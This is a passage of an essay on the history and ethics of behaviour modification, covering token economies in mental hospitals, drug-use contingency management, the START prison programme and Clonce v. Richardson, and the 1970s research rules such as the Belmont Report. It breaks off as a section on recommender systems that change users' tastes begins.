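In *Token and taboo* (1973), the law professor David Wexler argued that the *Wyatt* standards would make most of the usual rewards legally unavailable and would stop therapists from rewarding the usual chores. Therapists rarely mentioned that patients had to start out deprived, though they had presented their method as free of punishment. Wexler also thought the law had given too little attention to the goals of these programmes. A hospital that rewards patients for mopping floors may be preparing them for a job or saving itself the cost of a cleaner, and there was little research evidence that such work was good treatment.

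Many behaviour therapists replied that apathetic patients would work only to earn basic things. They argued that if hospitals provided those things free, patients would keep all their rights but stagnate on the back wards. Wexler took this argument seriously and described a case that supports it. LM, a severely depressed woman at Nevada State Hospital, was very overweight, and the worst moment of her day was undressing in front of the five other women in her dormitory. She and her therapist agreed that she would earn tokens by losing weight and use them to rent a private room. She lost a great deal of weight and kept it off, recovered from her depression and left the hospital.

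Under *Wyatt*, LM would have had a curtain from the start and perhaps less reason to diet. She had wanted to lose weight and had agreed to the scheme, so she was in a much better position than a new patient at Patton. But her success doesn't prove that nothing else would have worked, and the hospital had created the humiliation that made the private room valuable to her.

Wexler doubted that depriving patients was generally necessary. The psychologist George Fairweather's programme gave patients food, beds and recreation as a right and used only money and passes as rewards. It seemed to return people to the community at least as well as traditional token economies did, although it sometimes penalised a whole group of patients. Therapists had also never been forced to look for other rewards. Even some long-term patients had preferences that a ward could use, such as feeding kittens or having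 their eggs soft-boiled. Patients have no constitutional right to these extras, so a hospital can offer them as rewards without withholding anything it owes.

One therapist complied in a less appealing way, by putting every course of the meal through a blender and serving the mush free to everyone. Patients who wanted recognisable food had to pay in tokens. The mush may have met the nutritional standard, but it defeated the purpose of providing a decent meal.

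Another option was to let patients agree to give up their basic rights for the sake of treatment. In *Reflections on the Legal Regulation of Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings*, Wexler argued that confinement did not make such an agreement worthless, since courts accept plea bargains even though the defendant is trying to avoid prison. He concluded that coercion depends on whether the pressure is unfair, not merely on its strength. On this view, a patient's wish to go home does not invalidate her consent, but a threat to take away her privileges would.

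The harder problem comes when a patient who has agreed to buy her meals with tokens is hungry and has none. If she can withdraw her consent, as the Iowa inmates could under *Knecht*, she gets her dinner, but the tokens become much less effective at motivating her. If she cannot, the staff may leave her hungry under an agreement she now rejects. Wexler thought the right to withdraw would probably make the approach unworkable. This dilemma seems a good reason to reward patients with things they can do without.

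Other behaviourists objected mainly to being singled out. In *Singling Out Behavior Modification for Legal Regulation*, Goldiamond responded to rules proposed by the lawyer Paul Friedman and said that behaviour analysts had welcomed *Wyatt*. He pointed out that every psychiatric institution gives patients more privileges as they make progress. If the law regulated this only when a behaviourist did it, a psychiatrist could do the same thing unsupervised by describing it differently. Hospitals might also avoid useful programmes to escape the paperwork. Goldiamond was right that the theory behind a practice should not decide whether the law regulates it. *Wyatt* largely avoids his objection because it protects a patient's bed and dinner whatever treatment she receives.

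Therapists have since accepted much of Wexler's position. Athabasca University's teaching text *Token Economies* tells students they cannot use nutritious meals or a comfortable environment as rewards. The review *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia* reports that treatment guidelines recommend token economies for some long-term inpatients in settings that provide basic amenities.

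### Acts or desires?

In the Anna experiments, the women stopped doing ward work when they got the tokens for free. This is good evidence that tokens changed the patients' behavior but poor evidence that tokens changed their preferences, because women who had come to like the work would have carried on. Ayllon and Azrin had mostly used desires the patients already had, for privacy, sweets or a walk outside.

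A temporary reward can lead to a lasting preference if it gets someone to try something she then enjoys. A woman who earns tokens by washing and joining in conversation may find that other people are friendlier to her, and keep it up for that reason. Ayllon and Azrin advised therapists to teach only behaviour that would still be rewarded after training ended. LM kept her weight off without tokens, presumably because she preferred her new life.

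Rewards might also weaken an existing desire. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci published an experiment on intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. He gave 24 students an enjoyable block puzzle in three sessions and secretly timed how long they played with it during a break in each. In the second session he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Nobody was paid in the first or third session. From the first session to the third, average playing time fell from 248 seconds to 198 among the students who had been paid and rose from 214 to 242 among the others. The difference between the two groups' changes fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

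Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a clearer effect in 1973 among nursery-school children who liked drawing. Some children drew to get a certificate they had been promised. A week or two later, they spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for children who had received nothing. Children who got the certificate as a surprise drew as much as ever, so the difference seems to have come from drawing for a reward.

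Researchers who pooled such experiments reached conflicting conclusions. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 studies in 1994 and found that rewards did not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 in 1999 and found that expected, tangible rewards clearly reduced it, whereas praise tended to increase it. The two teams disagreed partly about boring tasks, which Deci and his colleagues left out of their main analysis because people have little interest in them to lose. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko included these tasks in a 2001 analysis and found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks but could reduce it in enjoyable ones, depending on how people earned the rewards.

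The two sides therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. A patient who had stopped washing years earlier probably didn't enjoy it much, so tokens had little enjoyment to reduce. They were more likely to reduce the enjoyment of a woman who already liked helping in the kitchen. But these experiments mostly involved students and children who were rewarded for a short time, so the results may not apply to people who lived under a token economy for months or years.

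### Paying people to stay off drugs

Clinics now use a similar method, called contingency management, with people who want to stop taking drugs. A patient gives a urine sample, often two or three times a week, and earns a voucher or a chance at a prize if the sample contains no trace of the drug. The rewards usually grow with each consecutive clean test and drop back after a positive or missed one. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 40 people dependent on cocaine all received counselling, and half could also earn vouchers. Three-quarters of the voucher group completed the 24-week treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

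The US Department of Veterans Affairs has offered such rewards since 2011. Among its first 2,000 or so patients, 91 per cent of samples were clean. But patients attended only a little over half of their appointments, and those who had relapsed were probably more likely to stay away. Lara Coughlin and colleagues reported in 2025 that veterans who received the treatment for stimulant use were about 41 per cent less likely to die within a year than similar veterans who did not. The veterans were not randomly assigned, so some of this difference may reflect who chose to take part. In 2023, California began offering the treatment through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, with rewards of up to 599 dollars a year.

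For someone with very little money, 599 dollars may be hard to turn down, and some patients enter treatment under pressure from a court. But a patient who fails a test loses only the reward, not her home or her dinner, and she can leave the scheme and still receive ordinary treatment. Many patients, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, also already wish they wanted to abstain, and the voucher gives them one more reason to do it.

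When payment stops, the effect does not disappear as completely as the work at Anna did. A 2021 meta-analysis of 23 trials by Meredith Ginley and colleagues found that people who had received rewards had 22 per cent higher odds of a clean test than people given other treatments, typically about six months after the rewards ended. A clean test does not show whether someone has stopped wanting the drug or has become better at resisting it.

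## START, a federal prison programme of the 1970s

The US Bureau of Prisons began rewarding prisoners with points in 1965, at the National Training School for Boys in Washington, D.C. Most of the boys had dropped out of school. They earned points through their lessons and spent them on snacks, clothes, better rooms, and games of pool or ping-pong. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in February 1974, the Bureau's director, Norman Carlson, said that the boys spent longer in school and learned more (*Behavior Modification Programs in the Federal Bureau of Prisons*, 1974). But the congressmen had mainly called him to explain START, a newer and much less popular programme.

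START (Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training) ran from September 1972 to March 1974 in a locked cell block at the Medical Center for Federal Prisoners in Springfield, Missouri. It took men from long-term segregation, where they spent almost all their time locked in a cell, away from other prisoners. The Federal Bureau of Prisons wanted them to behave well enough to return to an ordinary prison. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in *Behavior Modification Programs* (1975).

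### Who went to Springfield

Candidates for START had to be "aggressive, manipulative, resistant to authority, etc." and to have repeatedly failed to adjust to ordinary prisons. They usually had at least two years left to serve. The rules excluded anyone who was overtly psychotic, and staff later removed two men for this reason, one of them after six months.

Many of the men were dangerous. Carlson told the House Judiciary Committee that 19 of them had averaged 21 disciplinary reports each. Eleven had received new sentences for crimes committed in prison, six of them for murder. Their records included attacking other prisoners and throwing urine and faeces at staff. But a phrase like "resistant to authority" could also describe a man who was merely defiant, so it mattered who applied it and whether the prisoner could contest it.

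A warden proposed a prisoner for START, and the Bureau of Prisons' coordinator of mental health services accepted or rejected him. The prisoner found out only after the Bureau had accepted him, and he had no hearing and no way to object. Both sides in *Clonce v. Richardson* (1974) agreed on these facts, which the federal judge John Oliver set out in his ruling.

### Earning good days

Every day the staff rated each man in twelve areas, from hygiene and personal conduct to work and recreation, and marked each one "acceptable" or "unacceptable". These ratings determined whether he had earned a "good day". He needed a set number of good days to move up a level, and a flagrant breach of the rules could send him back down. After several revisions, the programme had an orientation stage and eight levels:

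| Stage | Needed to move up | Usual time out of cell | Showers a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | One week, and a stated wish to take part | Two hours' exercise a week | 2 |
| Level I | 20 good days | About 3½ hours a day | 2 |
| Level II | 25 good days | About 6½ hours a day | 3 |
| Level III | 30 good days | About 6½ hours a day | 3 |
| Levels IV to VI | 30 good days each, with an unbroken run of 7, 10 and then 14 near the end | About 6½ hours a day | 3 |
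| Level VII | 30 good days, with an unbroken run of 20 near the end | About 12½ hours a day | 7 |
| Level VIII | Eligible for transfer to an ordinary prison | About 12½ hours a day | 7 |

A man who never had a bad day would therefore need 195 good days after orientation, or about six and a half months. The staff expected most men to take eight or nine months. From level II, prisoners worked in the unit's brush factory, where pay rose from 21 to 31 cents an hour. Their spending limit in the prison shop rose from nothing to 35 dollars a month.

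The most valuable reward was probably an earlier release. Federal prisoners could earn "good time", or days off their sentence, and lose it by breaking rules. A man could not regain lost good time while he was on the orientation level, but if he completed START, the staff recommended restoring all of it. One man who completed the programme was released partly for this reason. The daily ratings could therefore affect how long some prisoners stayed in prison.

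Carlson said that by "behavior modification" he meant rewarding good behaviour, not punishing bad behaviour. That description is generous, because START could also demote prisoners. The rewards were also attractive largely because the lowest level was so bare. Wexler had made the same point about tokens in mental hospitals.

### What the lowest level withheld

The men had to earn access to ideas as well as ordinary prison comforts. On the orientation level, a prisoner could have a Bible and his hometown newspaper, but not the newspaper Muhammad Speaks or the magazines Ebony and Jet, which had a mainly black readership. The staff also kept out Marxist writings, books on the rights of Chicanos (Mexican Americans), and the Medical Center's own educational materials. In ordinary segregation, by contrast, the Bureau's policy let reading matter circulate among the cells.

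Catholic and Protestant chaplains visited on request, but Muslim prisoners had no opportunity to consult a Muslim minister. On the orientation level they could not put up the flag of Islam in their cells or associate freely with other Muslims in the unit. At least four of the first 21 men were Muslims.

It is hard to see how withholding Ebony would teach a man not to hit a guard. If the magazine was only a reward, the staff were making him earn something he could have read in segregation. If they thought such reading made men rebellious, they were also trying to influence his opinions by controlling what he read. Oliver did not say which explanation was right, but the ban raises a problem either way.

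The staff judged the men's progress by watching what they did and listening to what they said. They covered the door windows of some cells for up to six weeks, saying that the occupants were disturbing the others. The programme itself may have caused some of this trouble. There was too little space to house the levels separately, and men at the bottom level shouted abuse at those who were advancing and urged them to fight the programme.

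A prisoner could refuse to take part in START, but he then had to spend about a year in worse conditions, on the orientation level. GAO met one such prisoner, who left his cell only for two hours of recreation a week and the few minutes it took to collect his meals. He could join the programme at any time. If he kept refusing, the staff would recommend his removal after a year. Three men left as "disruptive" non-participants after 11, 12 and 14 months.

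### Ten completions, or seven

GAO counted 23 men assigned to START and ten who completed it, whereas Oliver counted 19 participants and seven completions. Carlson's evidence explains the difference in participants, because his total of 19 left out four men whom the Bureau had removed for not meeting the criteria. The three extra completions in GAO's count were men who had reached the upper levels when the programme closed and whom the Bureau credited with finishing. With so few men, the completion rate ranges from 30 per cent (seven out of 23) to 53 per cent (ten out of 19), depending on which figures are used.

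In August 1974 the unit's former manager reported that six of the ten had, in his judgement, adjusted acceptably. Three of these had left prison when their sentences expired, two were in federal prisons and one was in a state institution. The other four were back in long-term segregation, though two of them had managed for six months first. Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the congressional subcommittee, had visited Springfield with his colleagues in October 1973. They had gone through the files and found only one clear success.

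START had no control group. The Bureau regarded ten completions as a good result because almost everything else had failed with these men. Carlson added that most of the prisoners wardens had proposed but the Bureau had rejected were still in segregation. But those prisoners had failed to meet the criteria, so they may have differed from the START men to begin with.

Leaving segregation was also an imperfect measure of how a man had changed, because it depended partly on the wardens. Some refused to accept men who had completed START, and the staff kept several of these men in the unit for long periods while looking for another prison to take them.

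Even a fair comparison would have measured only behaviour, and a prisoner who still wanted to attack an officer could earn 195 good days by holding back. The two men who behaved well for six months and then relapsed may have been holding back, or what they wanted may have changed for a time and then reverted.

### *Clonce v. Richardson*

According to Sagar (2006), prisoners at Springfield sued in July 1973. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the public defender's office took up their cases, which the court heard together. The two sides jointly chose three experts to inspect START, including Nathan Azrin of Anna State Hospital. One expert was generally favourable to START's methods and results, and another was generally unfavourable. The third approved of the design of such programmes but firmly believed that they should all be voluntary. Oliver did not say which expert held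 which view.

Carlson wrote on 11 February 1974 that START would close, while the judge was still waiting for the final arguments. The Bureau had expected the unit to hold 30 to 35 prisoners at a time, but GAO found that it never held more than 15. It cost about 46 dollars per man per day, against 21 dollars for the Medical Center as a whole. When a congressman asked Carlson whether he had stopped START because it was compulsory, he replied that this was one factor but cost was the main one.

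The Bureau asked Oliver to dismiss the case because the programme had ended, while the prisoners wanted him to decide every issue. He rejected both requests. American courts can decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and to end again before a judge can rule. Oliver found that this dispute met that test, relying on evidence to Congress in which Carlson, the Bureau's director, had promised to go on using behaviour modification "whenever appropriate".

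He then ruled that the Bureau had violated the prisoners' right to due process by transferring them without a hearing. A month earlier, in *Wolff v. McDonnell*, the US Supreme Court had required minimum procedures before a prison could take away a prisoner's time off for good behaviour or put him in solitary confinement as a punishment. The Bureau argued that START was different because it was treatment, and because the men had already been in segregation. Oliver replied that the test was whether a transfer brought "a major change in the conditions of confinement", whatever the Bureau called the programme.

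Oliver concluded that START brought a major change even for men already in segregation. They lost reading matter and religious guidance, and the staff monitored everything they did and said. They also had to go through the programme to regain the privileges of ordinary prisoners, a requirement nobody could lawfully have imposed on them in segregation. Oliver wrote that START forced a man to submit to procedures "designed to change his mental attitudes, reactions and processes". He counted this as part of the major change, but added that a prisoner might have no constitutional right to prevent it.

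The ruling therefore gave future prisoners a chance to argue that they didn't belong in such a programme. The official who selected men for START later told GAO that he had also looked for signs of abnormal behaviour, such as a suicide attempt, which were not in the written criteria. A hearing would have given a prisoner some chance to discover and dispute this, but it would not have let him refuse simply because he did not want the Bureau to change him.

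The prisoners had also asked whether a man could withdraw at any time without penalty and be transferred out. Oliver declined to answer because all the men had returned to their previous prisons, and he thought any future programme would need examining on its own facts. For the same reasons, he did not decide whether START had violated the men's freedom of religion or speech or their privacy, or had amounted to cruel and unusual punishment. His ruling therefore left open whether prisoners had a right to withdraw, like the one the Iowa inmates had won in *Knecht*, from a programme that put pressure on them through isolation and lost privileges.

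Oliver also praised the Bureau's good faith and complained that inaccurate publicity had stirred up emotions. The case had brought him more letters than all his other cases of the past twelve years combined, and most of the writers did not believe Carlson's assurance that the Bureau never used psychosurgery, electroshock or other aversive treatment. None of the evidence in *Clonce* contradicts Carlson. But prisoners in California and Iowa had received frightening drugs, and the men at Springfield had no say in their treatment, so it is not surprising that people feared something similar there. Even Levinson (1975), in *Behavior Modification Programs in Federal Prisons*, discussed START under the heading of "Clockwork Orange" issues, after the story in which a government conditions a violent young man to feel sick at the thought of violence.

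### The control unit at Marion

In July 1972, two months before START opened, prisoners at the federal penitentiary in Marion, Illinois, stopped work. Officials put 115 of them in segregation, more than the existing cells could hold, and then set up a separate unit for those who would stay longest. They called it CARE (Control and Rehabilitative Effort), but later renamed it a "control unit treatment program" because names like CARE were attracting bad publicity. When a congressman asked Carlson to name the most significant mistake in carrying out START, he said the acronym had been "the basic mistake".

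Under the Bureau's rules of June 1973, Marion's unit should have resembled START, with at least three levels, clear goals and growing privileges. GAO found no levels and few, if any, goals. Prisoners could take classes and some could work, but otherwise they just had to behave for about a year. Some told GAO they did not know what the staff expected of them or how long they would be there, and the prison had not told them in writing. GAO concluded that the unit was in effect a long-term lock-up.

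The unit was meant to hold seriously dangerous men. Officials had sent 134 prisoners there by February 1974, but according to their files, the work stoppage was the only reason for 51 of them, and assault was the only reason for just three. One prisoner had killed himself, and in December 1973 a court had ordered the release of a group of the strikers after about 16 months because it considered their confinement out of proportion to the offence.

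Carlson told Congress that the average stay was nine months. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's figures for the 90 men who had left, 52 of whom had spent more than a year in the unit. Their average stay must have been at least eleven months.

In *Breaking Men's Minds*, a man whom officials had sent to Marion after he refused to work called the prison a "behavior modification laboratory". He meant the whole prison. GAO examined only the control unit and found very little method of any kind there. A prisoner at Springfield at least knew what he had to do to improve his situation. GAO considered START better developed than the Marion programme and closer to the Bureau's own policy, but the Bureau closed START and kept Marion's control unit, which by 1975 was the only one in the federal system. Goldiamond had warned that singling out behaviour modification would leave similar practices alone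 if they were called something else. The strikers at Marion got out because a court examined how long the prison had held them and why.

### Was the alternative worse?

Carlson began his defence of START by admitting to Congress that locking men up alone was one of the most harmful things a prison could do, but said he knew of nothing better for those who preyed on others. START officials estimated that about 1 per cent of federal prisoners were in segregation almost continuously. Carlson said he shuddered to think of a man going straight from two or three years in a small cell to the street. If that was the likely alternative, many prisoners might reasonably have chosen START's nine months of daily ratings.

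The need to protect other prisoners and staff justified keeping a violent man apart from them, but not taking away his magazines or his access to a minister. Like the hospitals that charged tokens for meals, START took things away and then let prisoners earn them back. The Bureau also ran the segregation units that were the alternative to START, so it was partly responsible for how bad they were. Martin Groder, a psychiatrist who had worked at Marion, told the House Judiciary Committee that some men who could not live among hundreds of others might manage in a group of four or five, though the existing prisons had no buildings for this.

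The defence also does not explain why START had to be compulsory. Men who preferred it to segregation could have volunteered. The Bureau was already planning to use volunteers at a new research prison in Butner, North Carolina, where Groder was to be warden. He said prisoners would have to agree in writing before going there, would not be penalised for refusing, and could return to their previous prison if they did not find the programme helpful.

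START offers little evidence that compulsion changed men who would not volunteer, though the Bureau could reasonably have replied that these included the most violent men, the ones other prisoners most needed it to change. The levels had no effect on a man until he said he wanted to take part, and those who would not say so spent about a year in their cells and left unchanged.

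## The inquiries and rules that followed in the 1970s

The Bureau of Prisons ran START itself, but other federal agencies paid researchers to find ways to change behaviour. According to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), the National Institute of Mental Health had supported experiments in treating prisoners' aggression with drugs and aversive conditioning. The Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA), which distributed Justice Department money for fighting crime, had also supported such experiments. By 1972 some members of Congress wanted to know who was checking this work.

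### Senator Ervin's inquiry

From autumn 1972 through 1973, Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, chair of the Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, corresponded with LEAA and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare about the behaviour modification they supported, particularly psychosurgery. His staff asked whether the people in these studies were adequately protected. They also asked whether the federal government should take part at all in programmes that might "alter the substance of individual freedom", a question that a review committee could not answer for Congress by reducing the risk of injury.

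The subcommittee published *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification* in November 1974. It reported a lack of effective review, heavy federal involvement, growing interest in predicting and controlling behaviour, and few serious attempts to work out what this meant for freedom and privacy. In his preface, Ervin argued that the greatest danger was the power to impose one's values on others. He wrote that a free society leaves political and religious preferences to the individual, so nobody should have the authority to remake another person's personality.

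Ervin's argument is convincing about politics and religion, but less so about a prisoner's wish to stab his neighbour, which a prison has good reason to discourage. However, a programme meant to reduce violence can easily spread to opinions, as START did when its staff kept out Ebony magazine and Marxist books.

In February 1974, before the study appeared, LEAA stopped supporting research that involved psychosurgery. Its administrator, Donald Santarelli, said the agency's staff lacked the skills to assess and monitor such projects. The suspension also covered behaviour modification. *Behavior Control Issue Unresolved* (Oelsner, 1974) discussed the ethics of behaviour modification in the New York Times a few days later. Ervin's questions probably contributed to the suspension, but LEAA was also facing reports that its money might pay for more operations on California prisoners. It could end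 its grants without a hearing or a new law, though researchers with other funding could continue.

### The National Research Act

In 1972 newspapers revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. The scandal did more than psychosurgery to persuade Congress to regulate research, but psychosurgery came up in the same debates. In September 1973 Senator Glenn Beall proposed a two-year ban on psychosurgery in any facility that received federal funds, while a commission studied it. Senators removed the ban because they thought they knew too little to justify one, whereas two months earlier the Michigan judges in *Kaimowitz* had treated ignorance of the risks as a reason to forbid an operation.

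The National Research Act became law on 12 July 1974. It created the National Commission, whose psychosurgery report came out in 1977, and directed it to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. The Act also required institutions applying for federal health research money to have an institutional review board (IRB). Committee review had been Public Health Service policy since 1966, and the Act made it a legal duty.

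A review board can prevent a wrong that a court could only compensate afterward. Federal rules issued in 1974 barred board members from reviewing projects in which they had a conflict of interest and required at least one member from outside the institution. This was an improvement on the Lafayette Clinic, where Ernst Rodin had set up the committees that reviewed his own project. But the institution still appointed the board and stood to gain from the research grant.

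### Research on prisoners

The National Commission began its inquiry into prisons by visiting them. At the State Prison of Southern Michigan in Jackson, two drug companies had put up buildings for testing new drugs on inmates, and about 800 of the 5,200 men had joined the pool of volunteers. Members of the Commission spoke to 80 prisoners, including some who took no part in the research, and none of the 80 wanted it to stop. The volunteers said that they were free to refuse and took part mainly for the money, and their strongest complaint was that the pay was too low.

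The National Commission nevertheless concluded that prison conditions did not allow sufficiently voluntary consent. It acknowledged that respecting prisoners could mean letting them make their own choices. But it favoured the view that when people regularly accept what they would avoid in better circumstances, respecting them means protecting them from whatever pushes them to accept it.

This reasoning could justify overruling almost any poor person who takes an unpleasant job. Ending the research would have left the men at Jackson just as poor, with one less way to earn money. The Commission partly met this objection by focusing on the prisoners' circumstances. Research that offered prisoners no health benefit could go ahead only if there were compelling reasons to use prisoners and the prison met a long list of standards, including adequate living space, good medical care, uncensored letters,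 and other work at comparable pay. Parole boards could not take a prisoner's participation into account. A man who already has these things has less need to say yes, so his agreement is better evidence of what he wants. *Wyatt* had taken a similar approach to mental hospitals by guaranteeing patients the comforts that staff might otherwise have sold them for tokens.

For research meant to improve a prisoner's health or well-being, the Commission required an IRB that included prisoners or their advocates. It told these boards to be especially cautious when the main purpose of a treatment was to make prisoners conform to norms that officials, or even society, had set. It said that conformity "cannot be assumed to improve the condition of the individual prisoner". Lobotomy's defenders had often made that assumption when they counted quiet patients as improved. Gabe Kaimowitz, the lawyer who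 had brought the Michigan case, took a similar position at the Commission's public hearing. He considered prisoners' consent always suspect, but would allow treatment research they had requested themselves if a committee looked into their reasons.

The federal rules of November 1978 were stricter than the Commission's recommendations in one respect: they ruled out the ordinary drug testing done at Jackson, even in a good prison. They allowed only low-risk studies of prisons and prisoners, research on problems that particularly affect prisoners, and research likely to benefit the men who took part. Most members of the IRB had to be unconnected with the prison, and at least one had to be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. The board also had to check that the rewards were not so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impaired a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. The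 FDA adopted a similar rule for drug trials in 1980, but suspended it after prisoners at Jackson sued for the right to take part.

### The Belmont principles

The National Commission's *Belmont Report*, which the government published in April 1979, set out the principles behind such rules. Unlike most of the Commission's reports, it made no specific recommendations for new regulations, and instead asked the department to adopt the whole text as a statement of policy. It named three principles:

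- Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to do so. In research, this leads to informed consent.
- Beneficence means avoiding harm and making the likely benefits as large, and the risks as small, as possible. Researchers therefore have to weigh risks against benefits.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so researchers should not choose people merely because they are poor, confined or easy to reach.

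Justice requires researchers to choose their subjects fairly, even when those subjects consent. If every patient on a locked ward freely agreed to a conditioning experiment, the researchers could still have wronged them by choosing that ward only because its patients were always available, especially if the treatment would later go mainly to people outside.

The principles can conflict, and respect for persons can conflict with itself. *Belmont* used prisoners as its example, since respect seems to require both letting them volunteer and protecting them from pressure to volunteer. It offered no formula for such cases and left the balancing to people like IRB members.

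### Oregon and California

Two states went further than the federal government and regulated psychosurgery regardless of who paid for it or whether it was research. Oregon passed its law in 1973. California passed separate laws for prisoners and other patients in 1974, and replaced the one for other patients in 1976.

| | Oregon, 1973 | California, prisoners, 1974 | California, other patients, 1976 |
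|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Nine-member state board with medical and lay members | A court, with an independent medical expert | Three doctors, two of them appointed by the local mental health director |
| What they examine | Consent and medical merit | Consent and medical merit | Consent and medical merit |
| If the patient cannot consent | A guardian can | No operation | No operation |
| Other safeguards | Right to a lawyer; surgeon reports the result to the board | Public defender for those who cannot afford a lawyer | At least 72 hours between consent and surgery |

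Neither state treated consent as enough. In Oregon, the board had to find that the patient or guardian had agreed voluntarily, and then that conventional treatments had failed and the operation offered some hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering. The board could therefore refuse surgery to a patient who understood and wanted it.

The states disagreed most about patients who could not decide for themselves. Oregon let a guardian consent for them, which kept a possible remedy available, but a guardian might agree because the patient was exhausting to care for, as Howard Dully's stepmother found him. California let no one consent for somebody else, which prevented this but also denied surgery to some people who might have benefited. Given how little anyone knew about the benefits, California's rule was safer. California's legislators also avoided the *Kaimowitz* judges'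 blunt presumption that a confined person could not consent, and they said that a diagnosis of mental illness did not prove this either.

### Surgery and electroshock in *Aden v. Younger*

In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), the California Court of Appeal considered a challenge to the state's first law for patients outside the prison system, which required three appointed doctors to approve psychosurgery or electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). In ECT, doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The treatment relieves severe depression but can damage memory. One woman who challenged the law, under the name Betty Roe, wanted psychosurgery. Another, Jane Doe, had undergone ECT and might need more.

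The judges agreed with the *Kaimowitz* court that the Constitution protects privacy of mind, but they reasoned that a law keeping a severely depressed woman from treatment can also restrict her freedom of thought, because her illness already interferes with her thinking. The state therefore needed a compelling reason for every obstacle to her treatment.

The California Court of Appeal accepted checks that patients were competent and had agreed freely, for both psychosurgery and electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). It also allowed a committee to refuse psychosurgery to a competent volunteer, because the operation was experimental and irreversible and no award of damages could undo a mistake. ECT was an established treatment with less serious hazards, so the court held that once a voluntary patient had given valid consent, she and her doctor were the best judges of whether she should have it.

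It makes sense to demand more review when a mistake would be permanent. Relying on whether doctors regard a treatment as established is riskier, because many doctors once regarded lobotomy that way. The judges themselves noted that the extent of memory loss from ECT was uncertain, and lost memories may not return.

The court struck down the rules for both treatments as drafted. It found the requirement that a treatment be "critically needed" too vague, and held that making doctors explain the case to a relative invaded the patient's privacy. The rules also gave patients no adequate hearing on whether they were competent. The legislature passed its 1976 law in response to this decision.

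California still has a law protecting prisoners' minds. The version that FindLaw lists as current in January 2025 lets a court authorise some physical treatments for a prisoner who cannot consent, but not psychosurgery. Barrett's *Court Bars Electroshock Therapy for Incompetent California Prisoner* reports that in 2022 an appeal court cancelled an order allowing ECT for such a prisoner. The lower court had not considered whether he had expressed views while still competent that would rule the treatment out, and any such views still counted even though he could no longer consent.

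### Psychologists and the British Parliament

The American Psychological Association set up its own commission on behaviour modification, which published *Ethical Issues in Behavior Modification* in 1978. Like Goldiamond, it advised against holding behaviour modification to stricter rules than other ways of changing people. It said that practitioners of every kind of therapy should follow their profession's ethical code. That is fair to behaviour therapists, but a professional code does little to protect a patient who gets tokens or injections from a ward attendant or a prison officer, who need not belong to the profession.

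Britain regulated particular treatments by law. Section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983, which covers England and Wales, applies to surgery that destroys brain tissue or its functioning, and to surgical implants of hormones to reduce men's sex drive. The patient must consent, and nobody can consent on their behalf. An independently appointed doctor and two appointed non-doctors must certify that the patient understands the treatment and has agreed to it, and the doctor must also certify that it is appropriate. These safeguards apply whether or not the patient is detained, and whether or not the surgeon is doing research. Section 57 remains in force after Parliament's 2025 reform of the Act, though surgeons now perform very few of these operations.

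### What ended the older practices

New drugs, lawsuits and cost did more than the rules of the 1970s to end the older practices. Drugs had largely replaced lobotomy before the rules existed, and lawsuits had protected patients and inmates in Michigan, Iowa and Alabama. The Bureau of Prisons gave cost as its main reason for closing START.

Federal rules had their clearest effect on medical research on prisoners, but even there some states and the Bureau of Prisons had acted first. Eight states had prohibited such research by 1975, and in March 1976, after congressional hearings, the Bureau announced that it would end the research. The 1978 rules made it harder for researchers with federal health money to resume it. Congress had less success in changing how prisons tried to reform inmates, because prisons seldom called these efforts research.

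The National Commission saw the problem firsthand at the prison in Walla Walla, Washington, where officials kept difficult prisoners in isolation cells until they agreed to join a unit that the prisoners largely ran themselves. Inmates in the unit sent men back to isolation for swearing or using jargon. Men in the unit praised it highly and said that isolation had made them think seriously about themselves for the first time. They may have meant it, but they said so while other prisoners had the power to send them back to isolation. The prison apparently kept no records of how men did after leaving.

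Michigan's Intensive Program Center at Marquette had a six-level token economy much like START's. Prisoners there told the Commission that officials could send them to the programme arbitrarily and that nothing in it would really change their behaviour. Neither prison ran its behaviour modification programme as research, and the Commission knew of no state or federal prison that did, so an IRB would have had nothing to review.

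*Belmont* explains why this gap was so hard to close. It defined research as work designed to produce general knowledge, and practice as work meant only to help a particular person. A doctor who tried something new on a patient was not doing research merely because it was new, although *Belmont* urged doctors to study radically new procedures formally at an early stage. Under these definitions, most of Freeman's lobotomies would have counted as practice. The distinction is reasonable, since doctors could hardly treat anyone if a committee had to approve every departure from routine. But it means a hospital could face more scrutiny for testing a treatment carefully on 20 patients than for giving it to 2,000 without recording the results.

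The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which lacked clear authority over private surgeons, also pointed out in 1978 that surgery, unlike drugs and devices, had no established procedure for proving that it was safe and effective. Oregon, California and Britain avoided the problem by regulating the operation regardless of its purpose, but only for a few treatments. In 1991 more than a dozen other federal departments and agencies adopted the general rules on consent and IRBs. These rules still apply mainly to research that the government conducts or funds, so they usually do not cover a company that experiments on its customers with its own money.

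## Recommender systems that can gain by changing tastes

A recommender system can learn to change its users' tastes without anyone at the company intending it, because users may click or watch more once their tastes change. The surgeons, psychologists and prison officials of the last century, by contrast, set out to change people.

### How a system learns to change its users

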